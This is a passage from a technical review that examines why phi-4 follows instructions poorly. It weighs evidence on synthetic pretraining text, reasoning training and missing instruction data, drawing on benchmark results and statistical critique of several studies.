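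The narrower spread in perplexity is weak evidence that the model's own writing became less varied, because perplexity on a fixed text measures how well a model predicts someone else's writing and is a poor measure of variety in its own. Models had written much of the text in both instruction datasets, so a model that had got better at predicting this kind of prose could also show a narrower spread. Sampling many answers to the same prompts would have been a more direct test. The team also shows no curve for a model given the same amount of extra ordinary text.

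Separate work supports the last step, that uniform pretraining text makes later fine-tuning less effective. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, trained models of 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens of real text plus synthetic text of varying diversity. To measure diversity, they repeatedly gave a language model ten random samples and had it sort them into clusters. The score is

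$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i}{S_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the number of clusters in round $i$ and $S_i$ the number of samples per cluster. Ten samples in five pairs would score 2.5, and ten samples in a single cluster would score 0.1.

Models trained on more diverse synthetic text were more accurate, both before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the smaller model, the gains before SFT levelled off as diversity increased, but the gains after SFT continued. Varying the style and intended reader of the synthetic text helped, but generating too many texts on each topic hurt. All eight tests were academic, mostly covering common sense and elementary science. The study therefore suggests that uniform text prepares models poorly for SFT, but it did not measure whether the models met explicit requirements.

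### The main experiment

Chen and colleagues trained a model from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, then on 300 billion more, of which 2%, or 6 billion, came from synthetic question-and-answer pairs about mathematics, coding and general knowledge. For SFT, they used a mix of instructions written mainly by GPT-4 and people. They measured instruction following with FollowBench and with MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates answers to open-ended requests out of ten.

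The table gives the results for these two models and for two attempts at repair. The academic average covers six tests, including MMLU and GSM8K.

| Model | Academic average, before SFT | MMLU, before SFT | GSM8K, before SFT | FollowBench hard rate, after SFT | FollowBench soft rate, after SFT | MT-Bench, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.5 | 38.1 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 40.0 | 5.45 |
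| After 300 billion tokens, 2% synthetic | 32.7 | 47.3 | 16.6 | 24.0 | 38.3 | 5.39 |
| Repair with 300 billion ordinary tokens | 31.4 | 45.8 | 13.4 | 25.2 | 39.6 | 5.43 |
| Repair by unlearning | 32.3 | 47.5 | 11.5 | 27.9 | 42.0 | 5.85 |

The academic average rose by 7.3 points, while the hard satisfaction rate, the share of instructions for which the model met every constraint, fell by 3.6 points. The starting model was already poor at following instructions. LLaMA2-Chat-7B had a hard satisfaction rate of 46.3% in the original FollowBench results from Jiang and colleagues.

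SFT raised the synthetic-trained model's GSM8K score from 16.6 to 22.2 but lowered the starting model's from 15.1 to 14.3, so the synthetic text did not make SFT less effective in general. If pattern overfitting interfered with SFT, it did so for learning to meet constraints but not for learning to solve arithmetic problems, and the mechanism as described does not explain this difference.

The team repeated the experiment with a different SFT dataset and different synthetic text, which consisted of many worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Several models generated these solutions, which made up 2% of 40 billion tokens. After SFT, the model scored 43.1 on GSM8K, compared with 34.3 for the starting model. Its hard rate was lower (25.1 compared with 27.3), as was its MT-Bench score (5.61 compared with 5.76). The large gain on GSM8K is unsurprising, since the model had trained on solutions to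 that benchmark's own problems. The fall in the hard rate is more informative because it shows the same pattern with another kind of synthetic text.

### The two repairs

If synthetic text caused the damage, diluting or removing its influence should undo it. Chen and colleagues first tried diluting it by training the affected model on another 300 billion tokens of ordinary text. The hard rate recovered 1.2 of the 3.6 points it had lost, and the academic average fell by 1.3 points.

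Their second method was unlearning, which trains a model to make certain text less probable. Normal training minimises $-\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The usual form of unlearning, gradient ascent, reverses the sign and minimises $\log p_i$. This has no lower limit, because $\log p_i$ goes to minus infinity as $p_i$ approaches zero, so training can keep pushing long after the model has forgotten the text. The team replaced it with

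$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\sum_{i \in \text{synthetic}} \log(1-p_i),$$

which reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives the token no probability at all.

The change also affects which tokens training pushes hardest. A model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the actual token's raw score is $1-p_i$ under gradient ascent and $p_i$ under the new loss. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens that are already improbable, whereas the new loss pushes hardest on tokens that the model predicts with confidence, and pushes less as their probability falls. This suits the purpose because the formulaic parts of a question-and-answer pair should be among the easiest to predict.

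Two more terms protect the rest of the model's abilities. One is the normal training loss on ordinary text that the model has already seen. The other penalises any change in the model's predictions on that text, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

$$L = 0.01\,L_{\text{forget}} \;-\; \sum_{i \in \text{ordinary}} \log p_i \;+\; \sum_{i \in \text{ordinary}} \text{KL}\left(p^{\text{old}}_i \,\|\, p^{\text{new}}_i\right).$$

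In the last term, $p^{\text{old}}_i$ and $p^{\text{new}}_i$ are the full distributions over the next token, before and during unlearning.

The team applied the forgetting loss to 1 billion tokens of the synthetic text. The hard rate after SFT returned to 27.9, slightly above where it started, and the academic average fell by only 0.5 points. Most of the earlier shift in perplexity also disappeared. Ordinary gradient ascent cut the academic average from 32.7 to 19.8, below the starting model's 25.5.

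Unlearning mainly hurt mathematics. The base model's GSM8K score fell from 16.6 to 11.5, perhaps because the unlearning loss suppressed the steps of correct calculations, which are also easy to predict, along with the formulaic phrases. SFT reversed almost all of this drop, and the finished model scored 22.0, compared with 22.2 without unlearning. In the repeat experiment, unlearning restored the hard rate to 27.3 and lowered GSM8K only from 43.1 to 42.0.

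The success of unlearning is the best evidence that the synthetic text caused the damage, because the method targets that text specifically. But the repaired model scored higher than the starting model, by 0.4 on MT-Bench and 2 points on FollowBench's soft rate. Undoing the damage should only return the model to its starting scores, so the procedure may have had some benefit of its own. The team does not report two runs that would have tested this: one with the forgetting term switched off, and one that applied the full procedure to a model that had never seen the synthetic text.

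### The missing control

Compared with the starting model, the synthetic-trained model had also trained on 294 billion additional tokens of ordinary text, which alone might have changed how well it followed instructions. A proper control would be a model given 300 billion tokens of ordinary text, the same SFT and the same tests.

Chen and colleagues ran a control of this kind only for the academic benchmarks. They trained the starting model on 40 billion tokens twice, once with only ordinary text and once with a mix containing 2% synthetic text. The academic average rose from 25.5 to 28.7 with ordinary text and to 31.1 with the mix, so ordinary text alone produced more than half of the gain. On HumanEval, the two versions scored the same. The team could have given both checkpoints the same SFT and compared them on FollowBench, but it published no such result.

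Longer pretraining can make a model worse at following instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests. They also trained smaller models and found that longer pretraining made the parameters more sensitive, so the same amount of fine-tuning destroyed more of what the model had learned.

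Overtraining probably does not explain the result from Chen and colleagues. OLMo-1B got worse only beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, while the synthetic-trained model had seen 650 per parameter. Springer and colleagues found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The pattern of scores also differs. Overtraining lowered OLMo-1B's academic scores after fine-tuning, whereas the synthetic-trained model scored 49.1 on MMLU after SFT, compared with 41.6 for the starting model.

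The repair with ordinary text partly fills the gap. If 300 billion tokens of ordinary text tended to weaken instruction following, a second batch of that size should have lowered the hard rate again. Instead, the hard rate rose slightly, from 24.0 to 25.2. The rise is small enough to be due to chance, but chance seems unlikely to have hidden another fall as large as the first.

This run cannot replace the control, because it began from a model already trained on the synthetic text. The harm might also have come from restarting the training. Chen and colleagues had trained the starting model on a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), and then continued at a fixed rate of half the original maximum. Going back to larger adjustments might disturb a model only once, in which case the second 300 billion tokens would do no further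 harm. The unlearned model trained at the same fixed rate and still scored well, so the learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The synthetic text probably caused some of the fall, but without the control there is no way to say how much.

### The size of the fall

The change on MT-Bench, 0.06 on a ten-point scale, is too small to support any conclusion. Because MT-Bench measures general quality rather than compliance with constraints, the argument for this view depends on the FollowBench results.

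FollowBench has 820 instructions. If they are treated as independent, the formulas that Miller recommends give a standard error of about 1.5 points for each hard rate and about 2.2 points for the difference between two models. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.6-point fall then runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of just under 1. A paired comparison would probably narrow this interval, because both models answered the same instructions. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be 1.5 points and the fall would be significant at the usual threshold.

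The instructions are not independent, however. They consist of 164 requests, each at five levels of difficulty, and a model that handles a request badly at one level may do so at the others. This makes the true uncertainty larger than the formulas give. The fall of 2.1 points in the repeat experiment is about one unpaired standard error, so it would be weak evidence on its own. Two falls are better evidence than one, though both experiments used the same starting model and the same test.

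A model judge scored part of FollowBench, and Chen and colleagues do not say which model they used. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a difference between two models, not create one, because they pull both scores towards the same value. A consistent bias is more worrying. If the synthetic text changed the style of the model's answers, for example by making them shorter, a judge biased against the new style could mark more constraints as broken.

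Chen and colleagues published only the totals. Results by type of constraint would have helped here, and would also have tested the mechanism. In FollowBench's example category, the prompt contains several worked examples, some of which follow a different template from the question, and the model must pick out the right pattern and ignore the others. A model overfitted to one pattern should do especially badly on this category and on format constraints, but lose little on content constraints.

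### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the missing control. In *FineInstructions*, the closest later study, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary text, narrow synthetic questions and varied synthetic instructions as pretraining data. To make the varied instructions, they converted about 18 million real user queries into templates, such as a request to compare one thing with another, and had models fill these in from web documents. No template accounted for more than 0.09% of the resulting instructions. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on each kind of data, using the same source documents and number of tokens.

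The table shows their results with about 300 billion tokens. MixEval draws its questions from academic benchmarks. MT-Bench-101 consists of open-ended requests, and a judge rates the answers out of ten. For the last column, a judge compared answers to requests from AlpacaEval.

| Pretraining text | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | How often the judge preferred the model trained on varied instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
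| Ordinary web text | 24.0 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Narrow synthetic questions and answers | 27.1 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Varied synthetic instructions | 33.0 | 3.9 | – |

Training on narrow questions and answers raised the academic score but made answers to open-ended requests worse, or at least no better. *Unveiling the Flaws* found a similar pattern, but this time there was an ordinary-text control. Varied synthetic instructions improved both kinds of score, which suggests that the problem is uniformity rather than model-written text itself. Patel and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

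This evidence fits the view imperfectly. In a smaller comparison, with 23 billion tokens and a different set of narrow synthetic questions, models trained on the narrow questions scored higher than those trained on ordinary text on every test, including the open-ended ones. The narrow datasets also pair their questions with the source document, while the test questions come without one, so models trained on those datasets faced an unfamiliar format. The models had no separate SFT, and the judges rated the quality of answers, not compliance with explicit constraints.

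Other studies support parts of the mechanism. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that rewriting web pages as tables raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, by 18.7 points, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 9.3 to 7.7. It attributes such losses to less varied language, and found that adding original web pages made up for them. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from several sources preserved more of the variety in a model's output.

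The harm does not always appear where researchers expect it. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) predicted that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on synthetic data would make it rely more on a known faulty shortcut for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it did not.

Even a model trained only on synthetic text can learn to answer in a required format. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several European universities, describes models trained only on text generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. The team found that prompting one large model with a rotating set of instructions still produced a narrow range of phrasings and formats. It therefore trained a separate model to write the queries and randomly set six properties of each one, including its type, style, complexity and intended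 user. Some tasks had explicit constraints, such as writing a text without a certain letter.

The resulting 600-million-parameter model gave usable answers to multiple-choice questions without SFT. Two models with the same design, trained on Wikipedia and on educational documents, gave no valid answers until after post-training. But the team ran no instruction-following benchmark, so it is unknown how well the model follows requirements such as word limits.

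These results make it hard to apply the 2-billion-parameter experiment to phi-4. Models generated more than half of phi-4's pretraining text, compared with 2% in the experiment, but phi-4's synthetic text came from about 50 types of dataset, each with its own prompts. If harm grew with the amount of synthetic text regardless of its form, the 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon*, whose pretraining text was nearly half synthetic, should not have done so well on IFEval. If uniformity causes the harm, phi-4's weakness depends on how varied its datasets were, which Microsoft did not measure. Chen and colleagues caution that they studied only a few kinds of synthetic data and did not try their repair on much larger models. The difference in size between GPT-4 and its 2-billion-parameter student may also have contributed.

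## The view that training for reasoning competes with obedience

Much of phi-4's synthetic text taught step-by-step reasoning, so its weak instruction following may have come from that training rather than from the use of model-written text. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before the final answer. It concludes that improving reasoning often makes models worse at following instructions, and suggests that this trade-off is inherent. The evidence comes from a new benchmark, a set of training runs and several experiments on the length of the trace.

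### MathIF

Most instruction-following tests use everyday requests, while reasoning models are trained mainly on mathematics. Fu and colleagues therefore built MathIF, which adds constraints to 420 mathematics problems. The problems range from GSM8K's primary-school questions to those from AIME, a difficult American school competition. MathIF's 15 verifiable constraints resemble IFEval's and cover length, wording, format and how the answer begins or ends. A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three.

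The test scores correctness and compliance separately, so an answer with the right final value counts as correct even if it breaks the constraints. As with FollowBench's two rates, hard accuracy requires an answer to meet every constraint, while soft accuracy gives partial credit. The table shows nine of the 23 models tested, each with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Correct, without constraints | Correct, with constraints |
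|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 61.4 | 68.1 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39.3 | 60.6 | 67.1 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.9 | 57.3 | 69.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.9 | 50.4 | 41.0 | 32.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.4 | 45.0 | 65.2 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 | 36.6 | 52.9 | 31.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 13.6 | 32.3 | 52.9 | 51.9 |
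| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.1 | 25.6 | 46.9 | 37.1 |

Qwen3-14B had the highest hard accuracy of all 23 models, including several with 32 billion parameters or more, yet it fully obeyed only half the prompts. The "Distill" models are Qwen models that trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

Among the 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters, those that solved more problems also tended to obey more instructions. The correlation between correctness without constraints and hard accuracy is about 0.77. Training for reasoning could still reduce obedience within each model, because the correlation may arise from developers with good recipes improving both abilities at once.

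Fu and colleagues also point out that most models solved fewer problems when the prompt included constraints. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this effect more closely in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They took problems that a model had already solved and added features of its own solution, such as its length or method, to the prompt as constraints. The model had therefore already met these constraints when it first solved the problem. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only 86.5% of the mathematics problems the second time. It solved 92.7% when the researchers instead reworded the problems at the same length, without constraints. About half the loss therefore came from changing the prompt at all. Fu and colleagues report no control of this kind.

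The team also reports that, in four models, answers that were both correct and compliant were rarer than answers that were only correct or only compliant. It infers that models often achieve one at the expense of the other. But when both success rates are low, this pattern can appear even if the two outcomes are unrelated. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B complied with 17.1% of prompts and solved 31.7%. If those outcomes were unrelated, about 5% of answers would be both correct and compliant, 12% only compliant and 26% only correct.

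Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN-Merging*, ran MathIF on two 7-billion-parameter models and reported how often each model both obeyed the instructions and solved the problem. The distilled model obeyed 25.9% of prompts and solved 53.8%. If the two were independent, it would have done both on 13.9% of prompts, and it actually did both on 12.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the expected rate was 20.0% and the actual rate was 19.8%. These figures show no sign of a strong conflict between reasoning and obedience, though a mild one could still be present, because hard problems make both kinds of success less likely and so push the joint rate above chance.

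### Training on reasoning traces

Fu and colleagues then trained the general and mathematics versions of the Qwen2.5 base model for reasoning, each in two sizes, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They had the reasoning model QwQ-32B write solutions to about 40,000 mathematics problems and removed those that were wrong or had traces longer than 8,192 tokens. About 18,000 remained for SFT.

They compared four kinds of training. The first was SFT on these traces, and the second added reinforcement learning. The third used only reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The fourth also gave the model a small reward for including the markers that separate its reasoning from its answer. Each cell below gives the average score on five mathematics tests, followed by how many of the 420 MathIF prompts the model fully obeyed.

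| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 / 42 | 13.6 / 67 | 18.9 / 39 | 20.7 / 41 |
| SFT | 4.2 / 33 | 23.1 / 33 | 14.4 / 33 | 29.1 / 34 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 12.5 / 33 | 32.8 / 32 | 24.7 / 30 | 40.7 / 36 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.6 / 40 | 28.4 / 44 | 24.9 / 35 | 32.6 / 33 |
| Reinforcement learning with format reward | 11.2 / 46 | 24.8 / 61 | 24.0 / 32 | 32.7 / 33 |

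The clearest result is for Qwen2.5-7B, where SFT raised the mathematics score from 13.6 to 23.1 but cut hard accuracy from 16.0% (67 prompts) to 7.9% (33 prompts). This fall of 8.1 points has an unpaired standard error of 2.2, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Reinforcement learning alone, which used no traces from another model, also lowered hard accuracy, to 10.5%, a fall of 5.5 points with a standard error of 2.3.

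With the format reward, hard accuracy was 14.5%, close to its starting value, but the mathematics gain was smaller. This reward did not depend on whether the model obeyed the prompt. The markers may have helped by separating the model's reasoning from the final answer, where a stray comma or capital letter could break a constraint. The four-point difference between the two reinforcement-learning runs could also be due to chance.

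The other three models provide little evidence either way, because they obeyed so few prompts before training. None of the training runs changed the 1.5-billion-parameter models' totals by more than nine prompts. After SFT, each of the four models obeyed 33 or 34 prompts, which is probably near the score of a model that ignores constraints. An answer may avoid a forbidden word or stay under a generous word limit by accident, especially when the prompt has only one constraint. Of the 38 prompts Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct obeyed, 32 had a single constraint.

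The table also contains exceptions to the proposed trade-off. SFT made Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B worse at both mathematics and following instructions. Reinforcement learning with the format reward raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 1.2 to 11.2, and the model followed the instructions in four more prompts than before.

Another limitation is that all four were base models, which had little obedience to lose. Evidence from instruction-tuned models is more worrying, although it comes from larger models. Fu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models that other developers had built them from. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 81.0% on IFEval, while s1-32B, the same model after further training on reasoning traces, scored 58.0%. The coding model OlympicCoder-32B scored 57.1%, compared with 80.0% for its predecessor. Both also did worse on FollowBench. Falls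 of about 23 points are far too large to be chance, so further training of this kind can badly damage an ability a model already has.

But these comparisons do not show whether reasoning itself weakened instruction following. The SFT examples were solutions to mathematics problems, apparently without added constraints, and the rewards did not depend on compliance. Any training that narrow might have had the same effect, even without long reasoning. To separate the two explanations, the team could have trained one model on short solutions to the same problems and another on long traces whose prompts included constraints. The second run would also have tested whether the lack of such constraints in the training data was the cause.

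### The length of the trace

Fu and colleagues propose that a long reasoning trace weakens a constraint's influence by putting more text between the constraint and the answer. They sorted the answers of three models by trace length and found that compliance fell as traces grew longer. Difficulty complicates this result, because harder problems usually need longer traces and the models complied less often on them. Qwen3-14B, for example, fully complied with 71% of GSM8K prompts and 20% of AIME prompts.

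Two further experiments changed the length of the reasoning directly. In the first, the team added the word "Wait" whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning, which forced it to continue. Soft accuracy on the GSM8K problems fell steadily as the number of extensions rose from two to eight. This method keeps problem difficulty from confounding the effect of length, though a model that has already solved a simple problem may have nothing useful to add.

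In the second, they gave the same model more reinforcement learning with different limits on the length of its answers. Answers over the limit earned no reward.

| Maximum length, in tokens | Average mathematics score | Prompts fully obeyed, of 420 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.1 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 28.7 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 36.3 | 69 |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 71 |
| 8,000 | 39.8 | 60 |

Across the whole range, longer limits went with higher mathematics scores and lower compliance. But the difference between the extremes, 80 prompts followed and 60, is slightly less than two standard errors. The run with a limit of 4,000 tokens is also hard to reconcile with an unavoidable trade-off, because it gained 3.9 points in mathematics over the model before this training and followed only one prompt fewer. When the limit was doubled to 8,000, the model followed 11 fewer prompts than at 4,000 and did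 no better in mathematics.

The team also tried repeating the constraint at the end of the trace, just before the answer. This raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3% and lowered its correctness from 70.0% to 63.8%, so it followed the constraint on 65 more prompts and solved 26 fewer. The trade-off was much worse for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which followed the constraint on 19 more prompts and solved 39 fewer. Since the repetition made the trace slightly longer, length alone cannot explain why models fail to follow constraints. The distance between the constraint and the answer is a better explanation, although stating the constraint twice may also have helped.

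Other researchers have found at most a weak link between longer reasoning and lower compliance. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared each model's compliance on the same prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning, then checked whether losses were larger when traces were longer. On IFEval, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15, and most were close to zero. The two distilled reasoning models had the most negative correlations, −0.18 and −0.16, which slightly supports Fu and colleagues. On a second benchmark with more complex instructions, though, those models' correlations were close to zero.

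### Reasoning switched on and off

If reasoning competes with obedience, a model should follow instructions less well when it reasons than when it answers directly. Li and colleagues tested this by asking models to think step by step about the constraints before answering. IFEval scores fell for nearly every model, including Llama 3 8B (75.2% to 59.0%), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (63.6% to 57.7%) and Llama 3.2 1B (49.0% to 40.7%).

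However, their prompt also required the model to put its thinking after one label and its answer after another. Small models may have struggled with this format requirement as well as with the reasoning. Some of the scores are also surprisingly low. Li and colleagues report 30.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without the added prompt, using the loose checker, while Qi and colleagues report 71.6%. Both teams counted constraints separately, so the difference of about 40 points must come mostly from other differences in how they ran the test.

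*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* offers a cleaner comparison. It used the built-in reasoning switch in Qwen3 models to test the same model on the same requests with reasoning on and off, and removed the reasoning trace before scoring. Reasoning slightly lowered IFEval scores at all five sizes, including by 3.5 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1.3 for the 8-billion and 0.6 for the 14-billion. Even the largest of these drops is not quite statistically significant. In four Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent, reasoning left one score unchanged and raised the others by 1.5 to 3.3 points.

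These average changes are small partly because gains on some prompts offset losses on others. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reasoning changed the result on about 109 of the 541 prompts, turning 45 failures into passes and 64 passes into failures. It helped with constraints that require planning or counting across the whole answer, such as a total number of words or how often a letter appears, but hurt with those that a single slip can break, such as a ban on commas, lower case throughout or an exact closing phrase. These groups were formed after the Qwen results were known, but the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models.

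Some of the harm came from changes in answer length. For constraints of the second kind, reasoning lowered the pass rate by 8.5 points overall, but only by about 2 among pairs of answers of similar length. Li and colleagues had read individual answers and noticed a related problem, which was that after reasoning, models often added a helpful explanation or translation that broke a rule. They also found cases where reasoning helped, for example with producing valid JSON or using a rare letter the required number of times.

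Li and colleagues also examined attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it predicts the next one. After reasoning, models usually gave less attention to the constraint while writing the answer, and the drop was larger when reasoning had led to a failure. Qi and colleagues found the reverse for a different kind of error, where models that got a problem wrong after constraints were added had given those constraints more attention. Together, these findings suggest that the problem and its constraints may compete for attention. But neither team changed the attention directly, so the difference could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

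### Constraints on the reasoning itself

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six open models, from 14 billion to 671 billion parameters, follow instructions about their reasoning traces. Each of its 300 mathematics and science questions came with one of six instructions, such as to reason in French, in capital letters, in JSON or within a word limit. On average, the models followed the instruction in their traces 15.6% of the time, and the best model did so only 25% of the time. When the same instructions applied to reasoning written in the main response, the models followed them 57.3% of the time on average.

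Results depended heavily on the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but none of the six models ever produced a trace in JSON or entirely in capitals. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words. It used up the limit by restating the request, then gave the right answer.

Following an instruction about the reasoning trace differs from following one about the answer. The model works out the solution in the trace, so a word limit there can restrict its reasoning. A model can also reason in lower case and then write a perfect answer in capitals, which is usually all the user wants. Training does little to teach control over the form of the reasoning, because the reward usually depends on the final answer. Kwon and colleagues suggest this as the likely cause of the low scores. If they are right, the models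 fail because training didn't teach them this skill, not because reasoning well conflicts with obedience.

Across the study's five sources of questions, models followed instructions less in their traces when the questions were harder, even after the team adjusted for trace length. Five sources are too few for a precise estimate, but the finding is another reason to suspect that difficulty explains part of the effect that Fu and colleagues attribute to length.

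Training can improve this kind of obedience, with some loss of accuracy. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 238 examples whose traces followed the instructions. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. With more data and longer training, compliance reached 44% but accuracy fell to 68%. The team blames overfitting to training questions that differed from those in the test.

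### Models that do well on both

Whether reasoning models seem disobedient depends partly on which models they are compared with. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct came from the same base model, which was specialised in mathematics, and the distilled model did better on both parts of MathIF. It obeyed 26.4% of prompts, compared with 9.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and without constraints it solved 65.2% of problems, compared with 46.9%. But Huang and colleagues found that the distilled model solved more problems than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while obeying far fewer prompts (25.9% compared with 48.8%).

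Pairs that share a general-purpose base model are more informative. Huang and colleagues report IFEval scores of 58.4% for the distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B and 68.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. For Qwen2.5-14B the scores are 71.4% and 79.9%, and for Qwen2.5-32B they are 76.5% and 78.6%. The distilled versions all reason much better and follow instructions somewhat less well, but at 32 billion parameters the difference in IFEval scores is small enough to be due to chance. Even in these pairs, the two versions' training differed in more than the amount of reasoning.

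Developers do face a tension between the two abilities. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes two late stages of training that merged the reasoning and direct-answer modes and then strengthened general skills, including instruction following. After these stages, the model's reasoning mode scored lower on AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The Qwen team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and chose to "accept this performance trade-off". Fu and colleagues would predict a decline in this direction, though this one comes from a single line of models.

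The smaller Qwen3 models nevertheless did well on both measures. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), those with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned both modes from the larger models, through SFT and then on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's predictions on them. A small model can therefore train on a stronger model's reasoning and still follow instructions. Later methods also improve compliance in existing reasoning models with no apparent loss of reasoning ability. Huang and colleagues merged in the weights of an instruction-tuned model, while Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added helpful constraints to the prompt in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*.

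Phi-4 is itself a counterexample to an unavoidable conflict, since its IFEval score rose sharply after Microsoft gave it further training on reasoning.

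## The view that the training data left instructions out

Abdin and colleagues thought phi-4 was weak at following instructions because its training data had included too little instruction following, and they predicted that synthetic data aimed at this skill would fix the problem. This is a simpler explanation than harmful synthetic text or competition from reasoning.

The training of phi-4's rivals fits this explanation. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) notes that many technical reports, including those on Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Tulu 3, describe how developers improved this skill, most often by generating synthetic data for it. Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B both beat phi-4 on IFEval by more than 10 points, perhaps because their developers trained for this skill and Microsoft did not.

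### Phi-4's successors

Microsoft has extended the phi-4 line several times, including with Phi-4 Reasoning Vision in March 2026. Two 2025 reports are the most useful here because they give IFEval scores from before and after a change in the training data.

Phi-4-Mini has 3.8 billion parameters, like its predecessor Phi-3.5-Mini, but scores 70.1% on IFEval, compared with 50.6% for the older model. Its score is slightly above that of Qwen 2.5 7B (69.5%) in the same table, and above the 63.0% Microsoft had reported for phi-4, a model nearly four times as large. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, the team generated a substantial amount of instruction-following data for post-training, the remedy Abdin and colleagues had proposed.

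At the same time, the team added training data for summarising and function calling (writing correctly formatted requests to other software), filtered web pages more strictly, and put more reasoning data into a pretraining set of 5 trillion tokens. No published training run isolates the effect of the instruction data, so its contribution to the 19.5-point gain is unknown.

Phi-4-Mini's pretraining text also included phi-4's synthetic data. If that data, or the emphasis on reasoning, were enough to make a model follow instructions badly, as the rival explanations suggest, Phi-4-Mini should have had the same weakness. Instead, its IFEval score rose, and its MATH score rose from 48.5 to 64.0. The synthetic data may have done some harm that the targeted data outweighed, but if so, the harm was repairable.

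Phi-4-reasoning's results are harder to reconcile with the omission view. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned phi-4 on 1.4 million prompts, mostly in science, mathematics, coding and safety, with reasoning traces and answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. Its IFEval score rose from 62.3% to 83.4%. A short round of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone then raised the score to 84.9%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The team describes no data written to teach constraints, which is the remedy the omission view proposes.

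The teacher's answers may have taught instruction following. o3-mini scores 91.5% on IFEval, so a student that copies it sees many examples of requests carried out as worded. The training also enforced a little formatting. Every example came with a standing instruction to put the reasoning in one marked section and the solution in another, and some of the mathematics problems called for a short, precise final answer. During reinforcement learning, a missing or malformed reasoning section reduced the model's reward. These requirements gave the model practice at producing a required form, though they don't resemble an instruction such as a ban on commas.

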